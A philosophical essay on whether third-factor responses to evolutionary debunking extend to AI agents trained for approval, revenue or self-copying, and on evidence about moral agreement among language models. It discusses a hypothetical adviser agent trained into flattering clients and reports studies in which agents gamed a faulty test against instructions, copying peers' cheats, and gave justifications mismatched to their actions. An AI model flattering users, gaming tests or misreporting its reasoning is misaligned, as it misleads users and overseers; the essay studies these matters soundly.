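Darwin's intelligent bees would get their values from selection for survival and reproduction, as humans do, but artificial agents could get theirs from other kinds of selection. A developer may keep the versions of a program that users approve of, or a company may keep the ones that earn the most money. A program that can copy itself might spread without anyone choosing it. Third-factor explanations rely on a link between what selection favours and what is good, so they extend to these agents only if approval, revenue or copying is similarly linked to what is good.

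Enoch, Skarsaune, Brosnan and Wielenberg devised their third-factor explanations for humans. Applying them to artificial agents is an extrapolation that these philosophers might not accept. It also assumes that such agents can have moral beliefs, and don't just produce sentences about right and wrong.

Human approval already shapes AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person compares two of a system's actions and picks the better one, and training makes actions of that kind more likely. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) gives the example of a system that learned to backflip from about a thousand such comparisons. The method is useful because judging a backflip is much easier than doing one.

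### Is it good to be copied?

For a program that copies itself, Enoch's explanation would become:

1. Selection favoured beliefs that led agents to get themselves copied.
2. Being copied is at least somewhat good.
3. So actions that get an agent copied are usually at least somewhat good.
4. So beliefs that approve of such actions are usually true.

Line 1 could easily be true, but line 2 is much less appealing than the claim that survival is somewhat good. People make many copies of a chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain, but nobody thinks each copy makes the world slightly better. Survival seems good largely because living people can enjoy themselves, look after their children and finish what they started. If copies of a program had lives worth living, making more of them might be good for the same reason, but the value would come from those lives rather than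 from the copying itself.

This comparison also raises a small problem for Enoch's claim that survival is good, because biological reproduction is a kind of copying too, and few people think it is good that bacteria reproduce. Perhaps the claim appeals to us because we imagine people surviving, and because selection made us want to survive.

"Earning revenue is somewhat good" is more plausible than line 2, because people usually pay for things they expect to benefit them. But ransomware also earns revenue. Approval is a better sign of value, because a user who approves is usually pleased, often because the agent has helped her. Still, approval and revenue seem good only to the extent that somebody benefits.

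### Agents that may feel nothing

For Skarsaune's explanation to work, training would have to make an agent *enjoy* whatever wins approval, earns money or gets the agent copied. The agent would then come to value what it enjoyed, and if pleasure is good for whoever feels it, much of what the agent valued would be good.

If the agent feels nothing, the explanation fails at the first step. In his reply to Street on pain, Skarsaune distinguishes disliking a sensation, being moved to avoid it, believing that there is a reason to avoid it, and believing that it is bad. Training can make a program avoid whatever lowers its ratings, and perhaps believe that low ratings are bad, without making it dislike anything. He also remarks that evolution could conceivably have produced animals that felt no pleasure and pursued whatever they believed would help them reproduce. Evolution doesn't seem to have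 done so, but engineers might build agents like that.

If the agent does feel pleasure, the explanation works well. An agent that enjoyed being copied would be correct to think that being copied was good *for it*. That wouldn't make it right for the agent to fill other people's computers with copies of itself, just as enjoying a meal doesn't make it right to take someone else's.

### Who benefits from the cooperation?

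Brosnan argues in *Do the evolutionary origins of our moral beliefs undermine moral knowledge?* (2011) that natural selection could track moral facts, though imperfectly. In his explanation, he assumes that cooperation promotes well-being.

People who cooperate usually benefit from it themselves. Artificial agents that feel nothing could cooperate perfectly without benefiting anyone, so the value of their cooperation depends entirely on how it affects others. Suppose two petrol stations let programs set their prices, and the owners keep whichever programs earn the most. Programs that never undercut each other would earn more than programs that compete, so they might come to believe that undercutting a partner is wrong. But drivers would pay more, and some could no longer afford to visit their families. If well-being is what matters, the belief is probably false.

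If two programs managed vaccine supplies for different clinics, and each sent spare doses when the other ran out, they might come to believe that hoarding is wrong. That belief would be true for the reason Brosnan gives. Agents that spread by copying themselves, however, might cooperate mainly with their own copies, at everyone else's expense.

### Believing that one has rights

Wielenberg's explanation extends to artificial agents most easily, because it doesn't require that whatever selection favoured is good. In a passage that Moral Apologetics quotes, he reports that most philosophers think that if anyone has rights, having certain mental faculties is enough to have them. On this view, if an agent needs those faculties to believe that it has rights, its belief is correct, whether the faculties helped its ancestors survive or helped a company make money.

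It is hard to say which faculties give a being rights. Humans who can reason and use language can usually also suffer and care about their future, so we rarely have to decide which of these abilities matters for rights. An artificial agent might have only some of them. If rights require the ability to suffer, an agent that could reason but not suffer might mistakenly believe that it had rights.

Training could also produce the opposite mistake. Selection probably encouraged humans to believe that they have rights, but users might dislike programs that demand them. Training for approval would then favour agents that believed they had none, even if they had some. Wielenberg's explanation does not imply that this belief is true, because it covers only agents that believe they have rights.

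### An adviser that aims to please

Suppose a company trains an agent to advise people who want to put their savings into a business. A hundred clients each bring a plan, and the agent can tell that 60 of the plans will make money and 40 will fail. If the clients rate the advice immediately, 90 percent of those told their plan is good will approve, as will 50 percent of those told it is bad.

If clients rate the agent a year later, they know how their plans turned out. The agent still gets approval from 90 percent of the clients it rightly encouraged, and now from 80 percent of those it rightly warned. It gets approval from only 10 percent of those who lost their savings after it praised their plans.

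| When clients rate the advice | Approvals for praising every plan | Approvals for honest advice |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 90 | 74 |
| A year later | 58 | 86 |

Immediate ratings therefore favour flattery, while delayed ratings favour honesty. Under either system, the agent might come to believe that pleasing the client is right. If misleading people about their savings is wrong, this belief gives the right answer in only 60 of the 100 cases with immediate ratings, but in all 100 with delayed ratings.

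Suppose that ten of the 60 profitable plans make money by selling flood-damaged cars as undamaged. Those clients will still be grateful for encouragement a year later, and the people who buy the cars don't rate the agent. The belief is wrong in these ten cases under both rating systems, so it is right in 50 cases with immediate ratings and 90 with delayed ones. The belief matches the moral truth when clients approve of the advice for the features that make it good and nobody else is harmed.

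*An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke* proposes a third factor that fits this example better than Enoch's does. According to the paper, the facts that make an act right or wrong also cause people's beliefs about it. When children burn a cat, the cat's pain makes the act wrong and also leads an observer to think it is wrong. With delayed ratings, a client's loss similarly makes the false praise wrong and leads to a bad rating that teaches the agent not to flatter. With immediate ratings, the loss comes too late to teach the agent anything. The car buyers' losses don't affect the agent under either system.

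This stretches the proposal somewhat, because the proposal concerns the immediate causes of a belief, such as seeing the cat, while the ratings shaped the agent's outlook earlier. But it doesn't matter to this kind of explanation whether the believer evolved or a company trained it.

### The agent's own defence

The flattering agent could defend its values much as Enoch defends ours. It could reason that training gave it beliefs that lead it to please clients, that pleasing clients is good, and that training therefore gave it beliefs that tend to be true. If we object that it believes pleasing clients is good only because of its training, it can reply that we believe survival is good only because of natural selection.

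Any agent that values what it was selected for can give a third-factor explanation of its values. Suppose there are ten kinds of agent, each with a different bridging premise about what is good, and only one of the premises is true. All ten can give such an explanation, so an agent's ability to give one doesn't raise the chance that its premise is true above one in ten.

Skarsaune's argument has the same problem. He says that if pleasure isn't good, most of our values are mistaken anyway. The agent could say the same about pleasing clients and its own values. Both statements may be true, but neither gives anyone a reason to think their own values are correct.

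One solution is to reject both defences. Korman and Locke imagine Neora, who has a strong intuition that there is an all-powerful deity. She learns that she lives in a computer simulation whose designers could produce conscious inhabitants only by programming them to believe in such a deity. She reasons that nothing could have prevented an all-powerful being from existing, and that she could not have existed without the belief, so she could not easily have been wrong. Korman and Locke think she should still give the belief up, because she accepts that no deity played any part in producing it. They add that anyone who trusts moral intuitions by default can hardly object to Neora trusting her religious ones in the same way.

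The flattering agent is in a similar position, since its makers gave it a belief for reasons unrelated to the belief's truth. It should suspend its moral beliefs under Korman and Locke's rule. But humans who accept a third-factor explanation should also suspend theirs, under both this rule and Koon's demand for independent evidence. So these humans can't use either one to justify keeping their own values while rejecting the agent's.

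A realist can argue that the flattering agent has a reason of its own to stop flattering clients if it wants them to approve of what it really does. People usually approve of advice because they think it is good, and most clients would withdraw their approval if they learned that the agent praised every plan. This argument doesn't work for an agent that cares only about ratings or one that values copies of itself.

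The realist's best answer to the self-copying agent is that its argument can have the same form as hers without being equally good. "Whales are mammals, so they breathe air" has the same form as "Whales are fish, so they breathe water", but we reject the second because we know that whales aren't fish. The realist can similarly claim to know that pain is bad and that copies have no value in themselves. She can add that we often judge actions by what happens to somebody, while the copier judges them only by the number of copies. The copier would reply that the number of copies is what makes an action right. No neutral test would settle this disagreement, but the realist may think she doesn't need one, just as she doesn't need to persuade someone who rejects induction.

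*Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty* points out that the realist's starting points, such as the belief that pain is bad, are prime candidates for debunking. So the realist's answer works only if she may already trust such beliefs. A third-factor explanation can't justify that trust, because the copier has an explanation of the same kind.

### Choosing values for AI

People who build AI systems have to decide which values to give them. Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments affect this decision, but they mention third-factor explanations only in a footnote. This section goes beyond their paper by connecting those explanations to the choice of values.

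In one thought experiment, an engineer has evidence suggesting that evolution has left human values "deeply, universally, and irremediably mistaken". She would have no idea which values to give an AI. She might tell it to follow whichever moral theory is true, but that decision is also a value judgment, so her evidence casts doubt on it too. A third-factor explanation might reassure her about human values, but a flattering agent could use the same reasoning to recommend its own values.

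Dale and Saad find narrower debunking arguments more plausible. Suppose people are biased against digital minds because our ancestors could cooperate only with certain kinds of partner. Learning this might give an engineer who had planned to ignore the preferences of digital minds a reason to include them.

Constructivists can't ignore such evidence either. Dale and Saad consider a simple theory on which moral truths are whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection. Someone might believe that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up that belief if she knew how it evolved. On this theory, evidence about how her belief evolved is therefore evidence that it is false.

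An AI might also apply debunking arguments to its own values if it learned that humans chose them, that natural selection shaped those humans, and that people often influence each other's values for reasons unrelated to truth. Dale and Saad compare this to a religious or political upbringing that backfires when a child decides that her teachers had too much influence over her. Third-factor reasoning would let the AI keep its values after learning where they came from, but it would protect bad values just as well as good ones.

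Dale and Saad recommend building AIs that err toward changing their values too little, rather than too much, in response to debunking arguments. Their reason is that a bad response to these arguments could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a good one wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. This caution would also preserve the flattering agent's values, which is one reason to accept their further recommendation that people be able to correct an AI's mistakes. They doubt that ordinary human feedback would teach an AI which debunking arguments to accept, since most people have no training in evaluating them. They think it would be better to train the AI to ask for approval before taking high-stakes actions.

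Dale and Saad also propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. To test it, researchers could present fabricated evidence that evolution led people to think premature death is bad, for reasons unconnected with moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. If the rules require unanimity, one vote against would prevent the killing. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the approach is unsuitable where doing nothing is dangerous, as when driving on a highway.

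The safety of such a parliament depends on whether its members make mistakes independently. If each of three members has a 10 percent chance of voting for the killing, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three vote for it is 1 in 1,000. If all three are versions of one model, and there is a 5 percent chance that a shared flaw misleads them all, that chance rises to at least 1 in 20. Dale and Saad suggest varying the members' architecture and training data as well as their instructions, which should make shared flaws less likely. But members that learned from much the same human writing could still share mistakes, as societies with a common ancestor can.

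## What each position predicts for artificial minds

Moral realism alone doesn't predict what artificial minds will believe or how far people will agree. *Moral realism and AI alignment* (Oesterheld, 2018) therefore distinguishes versions of realism by what they imply about AI. Realists like Huemer, who think that reason can detect moral truths, make the boldest prediction.

If realists such as Huemer are right, capable agents should come to agree about morality whatever training or selection produced them. A program built to price insurance and one built to play chess would both get 56 if they multiplied 7 by 8. Huemer should likewise expect agents to agree that cruelty is wrong, at least if they think about it without much bias.

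The pressure hypothesis predicts that artificial agents' norms will depend on their payoffs. Pricing programs may come to condemn undercutting, for example, but only if they earn more by fixing petrol prices than by competing. Agents with similar payoffs will agree on norms, whether or not those norms are true.

Cooperation naturalists expect much the same, but they think moral agreement depends on agents needing one another. An agent that could get everything it wanted alone would have no use for shared norms. It might still work out which norms help humans cooperate, just as an anthropologist can describe rules she doesn't follow.

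Dale and Saad point out that on a constructivist view like Street's, different courses of evolution would lead to different moral facts. Different kinds of training presumably would too, so two agents could disagree about how to live without either being mistaken. Korsgaard's constructivism predicts more agreement, because she thinks that anyone who values anything must also value humanity in others. Third-factor explanations make no general prediction, because what they predict depends on whether the agents' selection favoured something good.

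| View | Agents with similar payoffs | Agents with opposed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Reason detects moral truths | Agree | Agree in belief |
| Norms follow payoffs | Agree | Disagree |
| Cooperation naturalism | Agree if they need one another | Agree only where they face similar problems of cooperation |
| Street's constructivism | Agree if they have similar values | Often disagree, and both may be right |
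| Korsgaard's constructivism | Agree if they reason consistently | Agree if they reason consistently |

Agents with similar payoffs therefore provide little evidence compared with agents whose payoffs are opposed. Even the evidence from opposed payoffs can't distinguish Huemer's view from Korsgaard's, or the debunker's from Street's.

### Belief without motivation

Whether an agent could work out that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway depends on what moral judgments are. Internalists think that anyone who judges fraud to be wrong is at least somewhat averse to it, while externalists think that someone could sincerely make the judgment and not care.

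In *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would ever reach *widespread, accurate, motivational convergence*, which means holding the correct moral view and wanting to act on it. If externalism is true, everyone could learn the moral truth and ignore it. If internalism is true, people might avoid learning moral truths that would change what they want, just as some people avoid being told how much they should give to charity.

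The same doubts apply to AI. *The domain of orthogonality* quotes a passage in which Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. He thinks an agent could have this skill and almost any goal, even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) also argues that realism and internalism together wouldn't guarantee that a superintelligence had good goals. Internalism applies only to agents that make moral judgments, and a very intelligent agent might not make any.

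An AI that behaves badly is not much evidence against realism, and one that behaves well may have no moral beliefs at all. What an AI says isn't a reliable guide to its moral beliefs either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified more than 600 responses from 13 language models to six moral dilemmas, and found that some models systematically gave justifications that didn't fit the actions they chose. The paper suggests that training had taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally underlies such reasoning.

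### Will beliefs converge?

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even beliefs will converge. People with different values often agree today because they need the same things. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. With much better technology, the first might want to create beings in a state of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would think a waste. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the two to people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

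Like Hassan, they think pressure to conform also explains some of the agreement. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs if moral realism is true, but that the correct view would probably seem strange to most of them. If realism is false, they see little reason to expect agreement, because ethics has many "free parameters", which logic and factual knowledge don't settle. Two people might both decide to maximise pleasure and still disagree about which experiences are best, including experiences no human has had.

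These are good reasons to doubt that everyone will agree on the best possible future, which is what the essay is about. But the argument from convergence requires much less agreement. If AIs with very different origins all concluded that pain is bad but disagreed about which pleasures are best, their agreement could still be evidence for realism, even though it would fall far short of MacAskill and Moorhouse's standard.

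If the moral truth is strange to humans, that might even help the realist. If independent AIs all reached the same moral view, and almost no human had ever held it, they probably wouldn't have got it from us.

### Davidad's attractor

A researcher known as davidad, who directs a programme at the British research agency ARIA, is more hopeful. He thinks that independent minds would tend to reach the same idea of goodness by reflecting, and that some AI models are already close enough to get there. In dynamics, such an end point is called an *attractor*, and the starting points that lead to it are its *basin*. For a ball released inside a bowl, the attractor is the bottom and the basin is the whole inside of the bowl.

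In a 2026 interview with Vals, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he gives roughly the following argument that there should be a moral attractor.

1. Every mathematically consistent world exists, and many of them contain minds that can simulate other worlds.
2. Simulating a way of life gives it more weight in reality as a whole.
3. Minds in different worlds can't communicate, but they can guess what the others will choose to simulate and settle on the same policy, as two friends who lose each other in a museum may both go back to the entrance.
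4. They can't threaten each other, so the policy has to benefit everyone who adopts it, and it will attract more minds if it has room for very different ones.
5. The ways of life that the largest such coalition favours are the ethical ones.

He expects independent minds to value compassion, the relief of suffering, non-coercion and a variety of cultures. He doesn't expect them all to accept "one human, one vote", partly because it can be hard to say what counts as one individual.

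Line 1 is highly speculative, and someone could accept the first four lines and still ask why the coalition's approval makes anything good. Cooperation naturalists face the same question about cooperation. It is also doubtful that the theory is moral realism. Davidad calls the attractor mind-independent, and no single mind determines it, but it could still depend on many minds together, as the price of a diamond depends on its buyers. A commenter on the interview calls the theory "only a promissory note" and asks whether the largest coalition would be compatible with human flourishing in the near term.

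Davidad doesn't predict that every capable agent will find the attractor. He lost confidence in the idea for several years because of programs like AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself and acquired no moral outlook. He now thinks it matters that today's leading models learned from human literature before anyone trained them to pursue goals. He thinks this starts them close enough to the attractor that further reflection should take them towards it, beyond human morality.

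But then we can't tell from these models' agreement whether the attractor exists, because the literature they share could explain why they agree. Their agreement may still reflect a real attractor, but we would need other evidence to know.

Gabriel Alfour argues against davidad in *Dialogue*, another exchange from 2026. He says that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt, and that if morality were a natural concept like integration, whole classes of moral problems would have agreed solutions by now. Davidad replies that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined integrals rigorously. The reply is fair, but people could check those early answers by measuring, which they can't do with answers to moral questions.

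Davidad also says that talking to language models restored his confidence. Alfour worries that people who spend a long time with them come to think like them, and davidad believes that the models adapt to their users even faster. If either is right, davidad and the models did not reach their agreement independently.

Alfour predicts that the classic moral dilemmas will largely dissolve by 2032. As evidence, he would accept common knowledge of the answers to questions like abortion and euthanasia, provided that chatbots hadn't talked everyone into those answers.

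### Agreement among language models

Language models already agree with each other about many moral questions. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of seven models and five human annotators on 500 short moral problems. Three of the annotators judged each problem. Pairs of the three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) gave the same verdict 91 percent of the time on average, compared with 88 percent for pairs of humans.

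The difference was larger when they gave reasons. For everyday wrongs, annotators chose from a list of ten principles, such as harm and promise-keeping. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two annotators by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. The average overlap was 0.69 between commercial models, 0.42 between humans, and 0.35 between a human and a model.

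The models' closer agreement doesn't show that they are better than people at recognizing moral reasons. Each learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it probably the same. Two large opinion polls of one country will agree more closely than two of its citizens, but that doesn't make the polls a better guide to what is right. Developers also use similar training methods and sometimes train one model on text that another produced. Two of the seven models, from the GaMS family, are modified versions of Google's Gemma, so they share an ancestor, as the cultures of Tonga and Tuvalu do.

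Models can also turn a divided human opinion into a nearly unanimous one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models mostly share the majority's preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare, but hold them in an exaggerated, almost deterministic form. For example, 60 percent of people might prefer an option that every model nearly always picks. The survey also reports that models' moral judgments match those of human speakers better in some languages than in others, as we would expect if the judgments depend on the text available in each language.

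*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides further evidence for this explanation from inside the models. The study located the patterns of activity that correspond to six moral themes, such as care and loyalty. The relations between these patterns were similar across models with different architectures, and seemed to reflect the statistics of the training text.

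The judgments are also unstable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In 38 percent of them, the verdict stayed the same after small changes in wording but flipped when the story was told from a different point of view. Changing the format of the question had an even larger effect, and two formats produced the same verdict only 68 percent of the time.

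None of this shows that the models' shared judgments are false. But if the correlation between models is 0.5, agreement among any number of them provides no more evidence than agreement between two independent models, and the models learned most of their morality from humans. Developers could also produce agreement deliberately. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill warns that they might train digital beings to endorse whatever situation they were in. If digital servants were trained this way, their contentment would be no evidence that their servitude was just, however many of them there were.

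### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also acquire norms from each other after training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could pass by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required, but their instructions forbade this.

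When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. Among those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

In another experiment, Vaid connected 256 agents in a network where each could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others were always honest. Among the remaining 191 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the proportion of the 191 who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds, or to about 57 agents per network. Anyone who saw only the last round and counted 57 independent decisions to cheat would be making the mistake Galton warned Tylor about.

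It isn't clear how far the agents were copying a norm rather than a technique. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 percent, so approval mattered. But 68 percent is still high, which suggests that many agents simply picked up a technique that worked. Agents may also have broken the rule without thinking it was fine to do so, although they often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. And the habit didn't always last, since none of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

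Models differed too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So agents don't have to copy their neighbours, but a researcher who wants to count independent moral views has to keep the agents apart.

### A test with separate populations

A better experiment would use agents that had never read human writing about morality. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) proposes evolving artificial agents to obtain a non-human moral viewpoint, arguing that consulting more humans won't correct a bias that all humans share.

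Simple versions of such agents already exist. In a program called Avida, digital organisms carry lists of instructions that can mutate when they reproduce. Jeff Clune and colleagues added a possible mutation that made organisms help others to their own disadvantage. Organisms that helped only those with similar instructions did better than both the original organisms and those that helped everyone. In simulated worlds where one organism can gain only if another loses, cooperation doesn't evolve. This is what the pressure hypothesis predicts, but these organisms, like bats that return favours, have no moral beliefs.

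To test the other views, researchers would need agents that can think about how to behave. The experiment might go like this.

1. Create 40 populations of learning agents that never meet and have no access to human moral writing.
2. In ten populations, reward agents for helping outsiders. In ten, reward them for robbing outsiders. In ten, make the treatment of outsiders irrelevant to success. In the last ten, let every agent succeed entirely alone.
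3. Let the agents develop languages and argue with each other.
4. Ask them to judge cases in which they have nothing to gain or lose, and separately record what they do when they have.

If populations approve of robbery when they profit from it and condemn it when they profit from helping, their norms follow their payoffs. Debunkers, cooperation naturalists and Street could all accept this result, but Huemer would have to explain why so many capable agents failed to see the moral truth. If agents that never need each other develop no shared norms, that would also fit cooperation naturalism better than Huemer's view.

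It would be most striking if populations of successful robbers concluded that robbery is wrong. They might keep robbing anyway, which would suggest that externalists are right about motivation. Suppose that robbing outsiders really is wrong, and that each of ten such populations would independently condemn it with a probability of 0.7 if they can detect moral truths by reasoning, and 0.1 if their norms follow payoffs. If six of the ten condemned it, the result would favour detection by about 1,450 to 1.

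The experiment could be spoiled by human morality in the training material, which would be hard to remove. Dale and Saad argue that it would be hard to hide debunking arguments from an AI, because the relevant ideas appear throughout a large body of text. Moral ideas are at least as widespread, and even a chess book may call a sacrifice brave. The agents could start without any text, but then they might never learn to think about norms. Gudmunsen expects artificial organisms to reach something like a chimpanzee's social abilities more easily than human concepts, because language like ours has evolved only once and nobody knows what conditions it requires.

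Researchers would also have to translate what the agents said. If they assumed that a word meant "wrong" because the agents applied it to theft and murder, they would build the agreement they were testing for into the translation. They would have to identify the word by its role in the agents' speech, such as criticising conduct that did the speaker no harm. Researchers could also influence the results through their choice of simulated worlds, so Gudmunsen suggests choosing the worlds at random.

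The same norm could have different causes in different populations of artificial agents. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that populations of language-model agents can behave alike because of different social processes, and proposes disabling the possible mechanisms separately. If agents stopped condemning robbery once nobody could learn of their opinions, they had probably condemned it for the sake of their reputations.

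A more serious problem is that all 40 populations might use the same kind of neural network, and it might tend to treat similar cases alike. An agent that learned to avoid its own losses could then come to count other agents' losses as bad too, regardless of the payoffs. If there is a 5 percent chance that the architecture would produce as much condemnation as moral insight would, the result favours detection by only about 20 to 1 instead of 1,450 to 1. Adding more populations of the same kind could barely raise that ratio.

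Researchers could reduce the problem by using several very different architectures. But any efficient learner may prefer simple rules, and "everyone's losses matter" is simpler than a rule with an exception for outsiders. A realist could reply that "nobody's losses matter" is just as simple, so a preference for simplicity doesn't explain why the agents chose concern for everyone. A debunker could answer that training makes each agent care about its own losses, and the agent then generalises. Huemer and Korsgaard might both accept that description and say that this is how a rational agent discovers what it owes others.
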